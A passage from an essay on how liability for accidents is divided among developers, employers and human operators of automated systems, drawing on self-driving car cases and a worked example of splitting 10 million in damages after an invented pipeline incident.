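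*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes rules for when responsibility passes between a computer and a human who share the driving of a car. It argues that the law should take account of what people can realistically do when a machine hands over to them, so that a company cannot escape liability by returning control at the last moment. An equivalent rule for pipelines would hold the employer and developer responsible until the measured recovery time has passed. An employer could still count its operators as a safeguard, but only for the response time that its own tests support.

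One reason to keep operators responsible is that, at any given moment, the operator may be the only person able to prevent the harm. In the Benavides case, one of the plaintiffs' own experts agreed that the driver was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Operators also know things that nobody else can know in time, such as that they are exhausted or have a film playing on a phone. If they carried no responsibility, those most tempted to let the machine do everything would have one less reason to resist. Electrek, a news site highly critical of Tesla, also accepts that the driver bears most of the responsibility for the Key Largo crash.

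The threat of liability can influence only what a person decides to do, such as picking up a phone or skipping a check that the employer has scheduled. Operators mostly don't decide to lose track after two uneventful hours, or to accept without question an explanation that has been right 110 times, and the research on vigilance gives no reason to think that fear of a lawsuit would prevent these lapses. This suggests holding operators accountable for choices that break a clear rule they had the means to follow, and leaving responsibility for predictable lapses to the employer and developer, who can change the conditions that produce them. Some cases will fall in between. The Tempe driver made a choice, but in a job that the NTSB thought would typically produce distraction, and a court could reasonably give weight to both facts.

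### Dividing 10 million on the invented pipeline

In the invented incident, the operator's late response delayed the call to the emergency services but did not cause the fire. Suppose people on a nearby road suffered injuries that an earlier warning would have prevented, and their losses come to 10 million. The claim excludes damage to buildings that would have burned anyway.

A court gives the developer 40% of the fault because its assistant mislabelled the pressure drop and hid the alarm. The employer gets 50% for leaving permit work with a lone operator and letting the assistant filter pressure alarms. The operator gets 10% for not opening a display that was one click away. Another court could easily choose other figures.

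| Rule | Developer pays | Employer pays | Operator pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, and everyone can pay | 4 million | 5 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Separate shares, but the operator has only 50,000 | 4 million | 5 million | 50,000 | 9.05 million |
| Separate shares, and the employer answers for the operator | 4 million | 6 million | 0 | 10 million |
| The same, but the developer is bankrupt | 0 | 6 million | 0 | 6 million |
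| Joint liability, and the employer answers for the operator | 4 million | 6 million | 0 | 10 million |
| The same, but the developer is bankrupt | 0 | 10 million | 0 | 10 million |

Under joint liability, the victims can collect all 10 million from the employer, which then has to recover the developer's 4 million itself. If the developer is bankrupt, the employer bears that loss, whereas the victims would bear it if each party were liable only for its own share. The percentages of blame are the same under both rules, so they do not by themselves determine who bears the loss.

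The employer's liability for staff makes the biggest difference to the operator. The Benavides driver was on a private trip with no employer to answer for him, so his 67% share fell outside the judgment. The pipeline operator was at work, so the employer has to pay the 1 million. Employers can sometimes reclaim such a sum from the employee but rarely try, and German courts, for example, do not let them do so for slight negligence. The operator is more likely to lose a job, a qualification or, after a prosecution, a clean record, and the employer cannot bear those losses for them.

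Because the employer pays the operator's share of the damages, a developer gains by blaming the operator, while an employer that does the same saves nothing in the civil case. For example, moving 20 percentage points of fault from the developer to the operator would raise the employer's bill from 6 million to 8 million.

A contract can shift the cost again. If the developer's terms cap the employer's recovery from it at 1 million and the court enforces them, an employer that pays victims the full 10 million under joint liability gets 1 million back and bears 9 million. If the accident happens in the European Union, the victims can instead sue the developer under the new directive. The developer must then pay them all 10 million if the assistant was defective, and no contract can limit that. It can seek 6 million from the employer if national law allows, which would bring the employer's cost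 back down to that amount. An employer should work out both cases before it signs such a contract, and ask its insurer which of them the policy covers.
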